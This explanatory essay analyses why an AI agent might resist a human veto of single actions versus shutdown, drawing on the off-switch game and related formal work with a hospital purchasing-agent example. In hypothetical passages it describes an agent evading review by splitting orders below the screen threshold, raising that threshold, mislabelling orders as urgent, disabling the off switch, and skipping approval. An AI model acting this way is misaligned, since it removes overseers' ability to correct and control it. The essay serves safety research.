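# Human veto over single actions versus shutdown: which gives an AI agent more reason to resist?

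## What is the difference between vetoing an action and shutting an agent down?

An AI agent is an AI system whose behaviour is well described as choosing actions to achieve some goal. People who use an agent can usually veto a single action and let it carry on, or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". AI safety researchers have since asked whether a capable agent would let people switch it off, and much of the formal work concerns the off switch. A veto takes something quite different away from the agent than shutdown does, so the agent's reasons to resist a veto need to be explained separately.

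A hospital's AI purchasing agent, for example, might have the goal of keeping the store rooms stocked with gloves, syringes and dressings as cheaply as possible. Every day it compares the stock with expected use, picks suppliers and places orders. A purchasing manager watches the orders on a screen, where she can cancel any single order or switch the agent off. If she cancels an order for forty cartons of gloves, the agent moves on to the syringes, but if she switches it off, it never orders anything again.

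A *veto* is a human decision that blocks one proposed action but lets the agent keep acting. *Shutdown* is a human decision that ends all further action by the agent. Under these definitions, a manager who stops the agent on Friday and restarts it on Monday has vetoed the orders it would have placed over the weekend, but has not shut it down.

The *fallback* is what happens when the manager vetoes an action. The hospital may get no gloves that day, the agent may propose its next choice, such as a more expensive supplier, or the manager may choose an order herself. The agent's loss from a veto can range from very little to a fair amount, depending on how good the fallback is.

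*Resistance* means evading a veto or shutdown, disabling the mechanism for it, or manipulating the human who decides. The purchasing agent could evade a veto by splitting a large order into ten small ones, each below the amount at which orders appear on the manager's screen. It could also raise that threshold, or describe a needless order as urgent. *Deference* means submitting an action to the human's decision when the agent could have bypassed it. An agent that can't bypass the screen is confined rather than deferring.

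### Two powers in European law

The EU AI Act treats overriding a system and stopping it as separate powers. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by area of use and type of product. Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* as at 27 July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under point (d), they can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a purchasing agent, that might mean leaving no half-submitted orders.

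The match with veto and shutdown is rough. A veto comes before an action, whereas reversing an output can mean undoing an order that has already gone out. Point (e) also covers interventions short of a stop, and it does not require the halt to be permanent. The phrase "in any particular situation" matters more here, because it gives the overseer a power they can use repeatedly.

Point (b) of the same paragraph concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A manager with that bias stops reading the orders and lets bad ones through. The *human error rate* measures how often the human makes this mistake or the opposite one, blocking a good action.

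These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the section that contains Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

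### Changing one step and ending the sequence

In a model with only one decision, such as the off-switch game, blocking the action and switching off the agent have the same effect, because the agent has nothing left to do either way. They differ once the agent has another decision to make. The usual model with many steps is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards).

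At each step the agent is in some *state*. For the purchasing agent, the state might be the contents of the store rooms, the orders under way and current prices. The agent chooses an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a new state. Its *goal* in this model is to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Utility*, a more general term from economics, is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action the agent will take in each state, or the probability of each action it might take.

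Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. At 0 only the immediate reward counts. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. The value of the agent's position then splits into two parts:

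value now = reward from this step + γ × value from the next step onward

The part after the plus sign is the *continuation value*, which is the value of everything the agent expects to do after the current decision, as measured by its goal.

In the model, shutdown sends the agent into a state that it never leaves. Sutton and Barto mark the end of a task with an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero at every step. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot escape once it enters, which allows for shutdown procedures more elaborate than cutting the power. Giving the off state a reward of zero is an assumption about the agent's goal, and an agent whose goal assigned that state a high reward would try to shut itself down.

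After a veto the agent reaches the next step and chooses again, from whatever state the fallback has produced, which may be a poor one. If the manager cancels the glove order and the hospital runs short on Thursday, her veto has lowered the continuation value as well as that day's reward. Some actions also come up only once. If she blocks a five-year contract on the evening the supplier's offer lapses, the agent loses five years of low prices. So a veto takes only one step out of the agent's control, but its effects can last much longer. The agent is still running, though, and can limit the damage, for example by ordering gloves by courier on Thursday.

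### One veto, the standing veto and shutdown

The *standing veto* is the continuing arrangement under which a human may veto any of the agent's actions, just as a manager who cancels one order can later cancel another. An agent might resist a particular veto, the standing veto, or shutdown, and the stakes are different in each case.

Suppose the manager is about to cancel the gloves order. By getting that one order past her, the agent would gain the difference between its proposed order and the fallback, perhaps a few euros a carton. Now suppose the agent can change the setting that sends orders to her screen. That would save the gloves order and every later order she would have cancelled, for as long as the agent runs, and it might be no harder than slipping one order through. So an agent that gains too little from any single order to resist its cancellation may still have reason to remove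 her ability to cancel orders.

Like the veto, the off switch stays available to the manager, but she can use it to shut the agent down permanently only once. The agent's stake in the switch is its continuation value multiplied by the probability that she presses it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) uses "veto" to cover both cases. It defines the term as a standing human power to modify, cap, suspend or terminate an agent's goal or the agent itself, which includes anything from setting a spending limit to scrapping the system. Clark argues that, if an agent treats intervention as a loss, it can expect to achieve less of its goal the more inclined people are to use this power. The shortfall is the probability of an intervention multiplied by the loss when one happens. Clark holds the size of that loss fixed and says the result fails otherwise, but the size of the loss is the main difference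 between a veto and a shutdown. An agent could easily lose less under a manager who cancels one order in ten than under a manager who cancels nothing and has a small chance of switching it off.

### Does the argument for resisting shutdown apply to a veto?

The classic argument that agents would resist shutdown comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including self-protection, "unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot built to play chess. The robot plays no more games if someone turns it off, so it assigns very low utility to any action that allows this and will act to prevent it. Stuart Russell's version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite, is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're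 dead. The argument is called instrumental because staying on is a means to the goal, whatever the goal is, so nobody needs to have programmed in a wish to survive.

The argument that an agent has reason to resist shutdown depends on the premise that "being turned off means that you play no chess" (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). The corresponding premise is false for a veto, because a chess robot whose owner forbids one move plays its second-best move and carries on with the game. By the same reasoning, if losing its best move means slightly worse chess, the robot has a slight reason to keep its owner from forbidding that move. This reason is only as strong as the loss, which may be close to nothing.

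The premise can fail even for shutdown. Clark notes that an agent can achieve some goals without continuing to run, by delegating the work or starting a process that finishes without it. A purchasing agent built to place one order loses nothing if the manager switches it off after it has placed the order.

A related argument concerns how many options the agent has left. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), proved that under certain conditions the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open, and so avoids shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the result with one of their examples. An agent can move into a room on the left, into a room on the right, or into shutdown. Each room contains several states, while shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. If each state has a reward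 and the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, entering the right-hand room is best in at least as many of the shuffles as shutting down is. Thorstad describes an agent that shuts down because shutdown has a reward of 3 and no other state has a reward above 2. If that 3 is swapped with the 1 for a state in the right-hand room, the agent goes right.

The theorem concerns where an agent chooses to go and does not cover vetoes, but its reasoning extends to them easily. Suppose a human blocks the move to the right. If the agent then waits one step and chooses again, it has lost time but no options. If it is sent to the left-hand room instead and cannot leave, a single veto has permanently closed off the right-hand room. A standing veto restricts options more broadly, because the agent can reach only the futures that the human allows.

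Thorstad doubts that counting options reveals much about what an agent will do. If the shutdown state were replaced with a large enough closed network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep, the theorem would favour entering it. Either this gives designers an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, or a sophisticated agent would value counting sheep about as much as being off, in which case the number of states was not what mattered. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its own rewards, regardless of which actions would maximise a shuffled version of them. Turner and colleagues themselves caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. These are good reasons to put little weight on counting options, but they do much less to weaken Omohundro's argument, which rests on how much value is lost, by the standard of the agent's goal, when the agent stops. Lost value is therefore the better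 measure for comparing a veto with a shutdown.

Omohundro's argument assumes that intervention brings the agent no benefit. Clark makes this assumption explicit with the idea of a *settled agent*, which is sure of its goal and competence and sees no corrective value in human intervention. An agent can be certain of its goal without being settled. Suppose the purchasing agent has no doubt about what the hospital wants, but knows from its records that it sometimes confuses boxes with cartons and that the manager catches some of these mistakes. If she rarely cancels a good order, her cancellations help the agent reach its goal, so it has a reason to leave the cancel button alone. An agent that is unsure what the hospital wants can have a similar reason, because a cancellation gives it evidence about that. Either agent can use the correction from a veto on its next order, which it could not do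 after a shutdown.

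## What does the off-switch game say about a single veto?

An agent that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them correct it, because their corrections carry information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as a simple game between a human and an AI agent, and worked out when the agent does best by leaving its off switch alone. They were studying shutdown, but the game contains only one action and ends as soon as the human allows or stops it, so everything they proved about the switch also holds for a veto.

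### The rules of the game

The agent moves first. It is considering one action, *a*, and has three choices. It can carry out *a* at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose *a* and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

*U* is the action's utility to the human, who gets 0 if the action doesn't happen. The agent tries to get the human as much utility as possible, so both players want the same thing, but only the human knows *U*. The agent's belief about *U* is a probability distribution over the values *U* might have.

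| Agent's choice | Payoff if the human would allow *a* | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out *a* at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose *a* and wait | U | 0 |

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent finds a bulk offer on syringes. With probability 0.8 the syringes suit the hospital and the order is worth 10. With probability 0.2 they don't, and the order is worth −20, because the hospital has paid for stock it can't use. The manager knows whether they suit the hospital. If the agent places the order without asking, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it proposes the order to a manager who never makes mistakes, she approves a good order and cancels a bad one, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

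The result is the same whether the agent is unsure about the manager's preferences or about a fact, such as which pumps the wards use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that knew a human's preferences exactly could still choose disastrously if it lacked information the human had.

To cover humans who make mistakes, they write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action whose utility is *U*. The agent's incentive to defer is then

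Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value under the agent's belief. The first term is the value of proposing the action, since the agent gets *U* when the human allows it and 0 when she doesn't. The second term is the best the agent can do alone, by acting or by switching itself off. The agent does best to defer when Δ is positive. For the syringes and the perfect manager, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

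### Why an uncertain agent defers to a perfect human

A perfect human allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Compared with acting alone, an agent that defers to her avoids all the harm from bad actions. Compared with switching itself off, it gets all the benefit from good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min(expected harm avoided, expected benefit obtained)

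For the syringes, the expected harm avoided is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the expected benefit obtained is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 4 again. Neither gain can be negative. This proves the paper's Theorem 1: an agent never does worse by deferring to a perfect human, and does strictly better if it gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem about the value of information. A person who can learn something for free before making a choice never expects to do worse by learning it, because she can always ignore what she learns. The agent learns from the human's answer whether *U* is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know to choose well. Asking is still slightly better when the agent is very confident. If the syringes had a 99% chance of being suitable, asking would be worth 9.9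 and acting 9.7.

The agent benefits from the veto because the human stops bad actions more often than good ones. If the switch tripped at random half the time, proposing the syringe order would be worth 2, half of 4, and the agent would do better to place the order itself. A veto by someone who paid no attention to the orders would be no more useful to the agent than a random one.

### An agent that is already certain

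If the agent is certain of *U*, there is nothing left to average over, and the definition of Δ reduces to π(U) × U − max(U, 0). This gives

- −U × (1 − π(U)) for a good action, which is the loss if the human wrongly stops it
- U × π(U) for a bad action, which is the loss if she wrongly allows it

Neither can be above zero, so an agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something unless the human is sure to decide correctly. If the agent knew that the syringe order was worth +10 and the manager mistakenly cancelled one good order in a hundred, asking her would lower the expected value by 0.1.

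The paper's formula for this case appears to have its two branches swapped. As printed, it would never be negative, so even an agent with no uncertainty would have no reason to bypass an incompetent human. That contradicts the corollary the formula is meant to prove, that such an agent does best to defer only if the human is perfect. The corollary does follow from the definition of Δ.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion in a version where the agent learns the human's utility from examples of her choices and communicating carries a small penalty. An agent that is certain of her utility then never defers, even to a perfect human, because asking incurs the penalty and tells it nothing new. In 1,000 simulated games, agents that reduced what they had learned to a single best estimate never deferred, while agents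 that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. A settled agent is in the same position as the certain agent. Clark accepts that an agent truly unsure of its goal can prefer to defer.

### Off and veto are the same move

The game has only one decision, so switching the agent off is equivalent to vetoing its action. The payoff is 0 whether the agent is then scrapped or moves on to ordering dressings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the game a "one-shot decision problem" and leave sequences of decisions to future work.

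Several later papers treat the switch as a veto, whatever they call it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the game covers every case in which an agent could hand a choice to a person. In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, the agent might suggest a new risotto recipe, and a human who chooses "off" goes back to the best recipe she already knows. Later that year, their *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) renamed the off-switch game the "AI assistance game" and treated shutdown as a separate problem, in which the human also tells the agent to shut down or stay on.

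The off-switch game fits a veto better than shutdown. If a veto has no lasting effects, the agent's future is the same whether or not the human blocks the action, so it adds the same amount to every payoff and cancels out. Shutdown removes that future, so the game describes shutdown accurately only when the agent has no later decisions to make.

### When the fallback is worth something

A veto often leaves the human with something other than nothing. If the manager cancels the bulk order, the hospital might buy syringes from its usual supplier instead, which is a fallback worth, say, 3. Call the fallback's value *b*. The perfect manager now approves the order if *U* is at least *b*, and the value of deferring becomes

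E[max(U, b)]

For the syringes, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. Placing the bulk order without asking is worth 4, and going straight to the usual supplier is worth 3, so asking is still the agent's best option.

Theorem 1 still applies when there is a known fallback, because subtracting its value, *b*, from every payoff gives the original game with U − b in place of *U*. This holds even if the fallback is bad. Suppose cancelling the order means that a ward runs short, which is worth −5. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, which is still more than 4, because a perfect manager cancels only when the shortage is better than the unsuitable syringes. But the manager has to compare the order with the real fallback. If she forgot about the shortage and compared the order with nothing, she would cancel a slightly bad order and leave the hospital with a shortage that is worse.

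The fallback's value may also be uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues allow for this by having the agent estimate the utility of both the human's old recipe and the new one. A perfect human still picks the better of the two, so deferring is at least as good as either option alone.

### How many mistakes can the human make?

Real managers make mistakes. Let *e* be the human error rate, and suppose for simplicity that the manager cancels a good order with probability *e* and lets a bad one through with the same probability. With a fallback of 0, deferring is worth

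0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Acting alone is worth 4, so the agent does best to defer while *e* is below one third. Deferring is worth 6.8 if the manager is wrong one time in ten, but only 2 if she decides by coin toss, in which case the agent would do better to bypass her.

Of the manager's two kinds of mistake, only wrongful vetoes can give an agent that shares her goal a reason to bypass her. Suppose she never cancels a good order but approves every bad one. Deferring is then worth 4, the same as acting, so an agent that loses nothing by asking has no reason to bypass her. Now suppose she catches every bad order but also cancels half of the good ones. Deferring is again worth 4, and if she becomes any stricter, the agent gains by bypassing her. Automation bias therefore makes her approval worthless as a check but gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

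Wängberg and colleagues showed that this kind of calculation works for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. It needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The formula printed in their main theorem has an error: it counts the loss from bad actions that the human stops instead of those she lets through. The proof has the correct formula, which gives 8 − 12e for the syringes.

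"The Off-Switch Game" models a fallible human as someone who sometimes maximises her utility and sometimes minimises it. Benavoli and colleagues object that nobody behaves like that. The objection is fair as psychology, but it doesn't affect the result, because when a person has only two options, the wrong one is also the worst one.

When both error rates are equal and the agent would otherwise act, there is a simple rule. Let *H* be the expected harm from acting, here 0.2 × 20 = 4, and let *B* be the expected benefit, here 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent does best to defer while

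e < H / (H + B)

If a veto leads to a fallback worth *b*, harm and benefit are measured from *b* instead of 0. If the fallback is the usual supplier, worth 3, the limit on the manager's error rate rises from 33% to about 45%. If a cancellation means a shortage worth −5, the limit falls to 20%. A better fallback lets the agent tolerate more errors from the manager, mainly because a wrongful veto then loses less value.

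#### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

People are more likely to get a decision wrong when it hardly matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who is nearly always right about very good or very bad actions and close to tossing a coin when *U* is near 0:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. At 0 she is perfect, and as it grows without limit she chooses at random.

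Their Theorem 2 gives the agent's incentive when its belief about *U* is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². It holds for this human and for others whose chance of approving changes smoothly with *U*:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The proof uses the fact that, when U is normally distributed, E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. Substituting this into the definition of Δ gives the theorem.

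The first term is what the agent gains because the human doesn't overrule it at random, and the second is what it would lose if she did. The gain is large when the agent is very uncertain about how good the action is and the human's approval depends strongly on how good it is. If the agent is certain, σ² is 0 and only the loss remains.

Suppose the agent's belief is normally distributed with the same mean and spread as in the syringe example, μ = 4 and σ = 12. With a perfect manager, the first term is about 4.5 and the second about 1.5, so the agent gains about 3 by deferring. With a manager who tosses a coin, the first term is 0 and the second is 2, so the agent loses 2 by deferring.

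To illustrate the case for not deferring to a human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Letting the toddler veto individual turns would be just as unwise.

Making an agent as uncertain as possible to secure its deference would also make it less useful. In simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value for the human. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. An agent that can't tell good orders from bad ones will ask about all of them and also make poor suggestions.

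#### A confident agent and an unreliable answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of human error can be enough to end deference. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would want it. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice has an expected utility of 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

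The purchasing agent was 80% sure of its order but could still tolerate errors up to 33%, so the difference in confidence explains only part of the gap. The stakes explain most of it. A bad hotel harms Alice by 5 on average and a good one benefits her by 45, whereas bad syringes do twice as much harm as good ones do good. An agent is therefore most likely to skip approval for actions it expects to be very good and at worst mildly bad.

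Misleading answers are common enough for this to matter. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may say yes to be polite or not know what she wants. Neth adds that the comparison with free information is weaker than it looks, because an agent that defers doesn't only learn the answer but also gives up the option of going ahead after a "no". With an error rate of 2%, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice but not to defer to her. Deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and keeping the choice is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer.

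Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar problem. In their game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The purchasing agent could ask a nurse about the pumps and then place the order where the manager can't see it, without having to disable a switch.

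One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler. Neth accepts this where the agent's initial beliefs are sensible, but argues that ignoring the answer defeats the purpose of the game. An uncertain agent was attractive because it would always ask, so nobody would have to write down human preferences correctly. If it asks only when its initial beliefs favour asking, somebody has to get those beliefs right, which may be just as hard. This objection is serious and applies unchanged to vetoes.

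Neth also questions whether agents would value information at all. Neth takes the theorem about free information from a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly. These points show that deference isn't guaranteed, but unlike the hotel example, they don't show how often it would fail.

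### When the agent knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. A manager looking at one line on a screen usually knows less about that order than the agent that prepared it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each side has information that the other lacks. They kept the other ideal conditions: the human is rational, both sides want the same outcome, asking takes no time or effort, and there is only one round.

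Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has code that might do it. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

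| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 can't tell whether the payoff would be +3 or −5, which average −1, so she refuses. For a user with version 2.0, the payoff would be −1 or +5, which average +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

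They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user with version 1.0 still refuses and the user with version 2.0 still agrees, but the expected payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. So even a perfectly rational user is better off when an assistant with exactly her interests acts without asking her half the time.

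In this example, "off" means that the files stay on the disk. Nobody decommissions the assistant, and the outcome would be the same if the assistant moved on to another task. So the example is at least as much about skipping a request for approval as about disabling a switch.

If the user knew everything relevant that the assistant knew, always asking would again be among the best policies. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows, it never needs to ask. Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more doesn't always move the agent towards asking.

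In a second version of the game there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by always asking, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. When the user knows more, she gets a better result, but the assistant asks her less often.

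This happens because a request for approval gives the user information. If the assistant asks only about code B, the user knows from the request that the code is B, and with the full version number she can refuse in exactly the one case that would crash her computer. If it asked about both types, the request wouldn't tell her which type the code was, and the best payoff would fall to 7/6.

Letting the assistant explain itself can also make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues added a round of messages, sent without penalty, before the decision. They constructed games in which giving the assistant one more message to choose from takes it from always asking to almost never asking. But if it can report everything it has observed, always asking is again among the best policies. This suggests some caution about adding, for example, a short field for the agent's reasons to a purchasing system.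 The field would help the manager and the agent get better results, but it wouldn't necessarily lead the agent to submit more orders for approval.

These are existence proofs, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. By construction, the agent also skips approval only when this raises the expected payoff for both sides. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, perhaps including being asked. That worry is reasonable, but many users would probably be glad to get fewer requests when the stakes of a single action are small.

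In Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, "off" explicitly lasts only one round, so it is a veto. The paper describes a case in which skipping approval causes damage. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see this. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30% and values a safe retrieval at +430 and a hazardous one at −840, so she expects the retrieval to be worth +49 and would approve it if asked. The robot can predict her answer, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it pulls the item without asking, and the stack falls.

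The failure disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when something is wrong, because she would then treat the request as a warning and stop the retrieval. The robot isn't sure that she minds stacks falling, but asking is then worthwhile if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that she does. That threshold is the loss from asking divided by the harm avoided (100/840). A veto is therefore more useful to both sides if requests for approval are rare enough for the operator to treat them as warnings.

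Tong's robot can only act or ask. In the original off-switch game, it could also have dropped the plan itself, which might have prevented the accident without any veto. *The Oversight Game* (2025) uses a similar choice but involves no uncertainty about preferences, and focuses on when to use limited human attention.

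## How much does an agent lose from one veto, and how much from a shutdown?

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so it leaves out the agent's remaining work, which the agent can still do after a veto but not after a shutdown. To compare the losses from a veto and a shutdown, take an agent that is sure its proposed action is good and has more work to do afterwards.

The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted continuation value of the state it leads to. If being off is worth 0, then

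loss from a veto = value of the best action − value of the fallback

loss from shutdown = value of the best action

If a vetoed agent can take its next choice instead, it loses only the difference in value between its best action and its second best. An agent that is shut down loses the immediate reward and all the future reward it expected.

Suppose the purchasing agent knows that the bulk syringe order is good and worth 10. The usual supplier's syringes are worth 3, and the agent's later work is worth 50 whichever syringes the hospital buys. Including that later work, the best action is worth 60 and the fallback 53. The agent therefore loses 7 if the manager cancels the bulk order and 60 if she switches the agent off.

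The two losses differ by 53, the value of the fallback. In general, the difference equals the fallback's value, because that is all that remains when the first formula is subtracted from the second. The agent therefore loses much less from a veto than from a shutdown when it still has something good to do after the veto.

### Many options and one veto

Suppose an agent chooses once among *n* options whose values are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, it loses 1/n as much from a veto of its best option as from a shutdown, which removes all of them. The *n* values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The best option lies one piece above the second best and *n* pieces above 0, so the agent loses 1/(n + 1) on average from the veto and n/(n + 1) from the shutdown.

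| Number of options | Average loss from a veto | Average loss from shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Any later work that the veto leaves untouched would add to the right-hand column only.

The assumption of evenly spread values makes the loss from a veto small, because an agent with many such options nearly always has a close substitute for the best one. The assumption is probably realistic for gloves, but less so for choices where a few options are far better than the rest, such as which research project to fund. Suppose instead that options become four times rarer each time their value doubles (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2). The average value of the second-best option is then half that of the best, whether there are ten options or a thousand, so the agent loses half as much on average from a veto as from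 a shutdown.

### When a veto costs as much as shutdown, or more

If the blocked action is the only route to the agent's goal, the fallback is worth 0 and the agent loses as much from the veto as from a shutdown. Suppose the hospital sets up an agent only to bid for a used scanner at tonight's auction. If the manager blocks the bid, the agent is still running but has nothing left to achieve.

Whether an action is critical in this sense depends on how much the goal covers. Suppose a chess robot loses a game because its owner forbids the only move that avoids checkmate. If its goal was to win that game, the veto was as bad for it as a shutdown, but if its goal is to win as many games as possible, it can still pursue that goal in the next game.

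The loss from a veto also depends on whether the agent gets another chance to take the action. If the agent can propose the same action again one step later, and the human then allows it, the veto has only delayed the reward. The agent loses (1 − γ) times the action's value, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, that is one hundredth of what the agent would lose from a shutdown.

An agent loses more from a veto than from a shutdown when the fallback is worse than being off. For example, a driverless delivery van might be halfway through a turn across oncoming traffic when its remote operator vetoes the next movement. The fallback is to do nothing, so the van stops in the middle of the junction. Suppose its remaining deliveries are worth 20, and stopping there carries a 30% chance of a collision that has a value of −100 and ends the deliveries. The fallback is then worth 0.7 × 20 −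 0.3 × 100 = −16, so the van loses 36 from the veto. If the shutdown procedure takes the van to the kerb before turning it off, the van loses only the 20 from its remaining deliveries.

The comparison depends on that procedure. If shutdown cuts the power in the junction, the van faces the same risk of collision and makes no more deliveries even if it avoids one. Being off is then worth −30 instead of 0, and the van loses 50 from a shutdown. Designers who want an agent to have little reason to resist therefore need both a safe fallback for vetoes and a safe way to stop.

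### Later work and the reason to defer

So far the agent has been sure that its action was good. An unsure agent also gains from being corrected, and later work affects that gain differently under a veto and a shutdown. Return to the syringe order that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and let *V* be the value of the agent's later work. The manager always recognises a bad order. The agent's expected payoffs are:

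- 4 + V if it places the order without asking
- 8 + V if it asks and the manager cancels a bad order
- 8 + 0.8V if it asks and she responds to a bad order by switching it off

With a cancel button, asking is better by 4 whatever *V* is. With an off switch, asking is better only if 8 + 0.8*V* is greater than 4 + *V*, which means *V* must be below 20. This threshold equals the harm from a bad order because asking makes a difference only when the order is bad, and then it saves the hospital 20 but loses it *V*. The probability of a bad order therefore doesn't affect the threshold.

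Later work also makes the agent less tolerant of human error. With a cancel button, the agent still does best to ask while the manager's error rate *e* is below one third, whatever *V* is. With an off switch, the limit is

e < (4 − 0.2V) / (12 + 0.6V)

At V = 10 this is one ninth. A wrongful shutdown now loses 20, the combined value of the good order and the later work, while a wrongful cancellation loses 10.

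#### A manager who counts the later work

The threshold of 20 assumes that the manager switches the agent off over any bad order, but a sensible manager wouldn't. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a rational human switches the agent off only if that raises her own utility. If *V* is 50, such a manager gets −20 + 50 = 30 by letting a bad order through and 0 by switching the agent off, so she lets the order through.

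| Later work (V) | Agent doesn't ask | Asks, manager shuts it down over any bad order | Asks, manager shuts it down only if worthwhile | Asks, manager cancels bad orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| 50 | 54 | 48 | 54 | 58 |

If the manager counts the later work, the agent never does worse by asking, as in Theorem 1 of the off-switch game. Adding 50 for that work turns outcomes of +10 and −20 into 60 and 30, both better than being off. The manager would approve the action in either case, so the agent learns nothing from her answer and gains nothing by asking.

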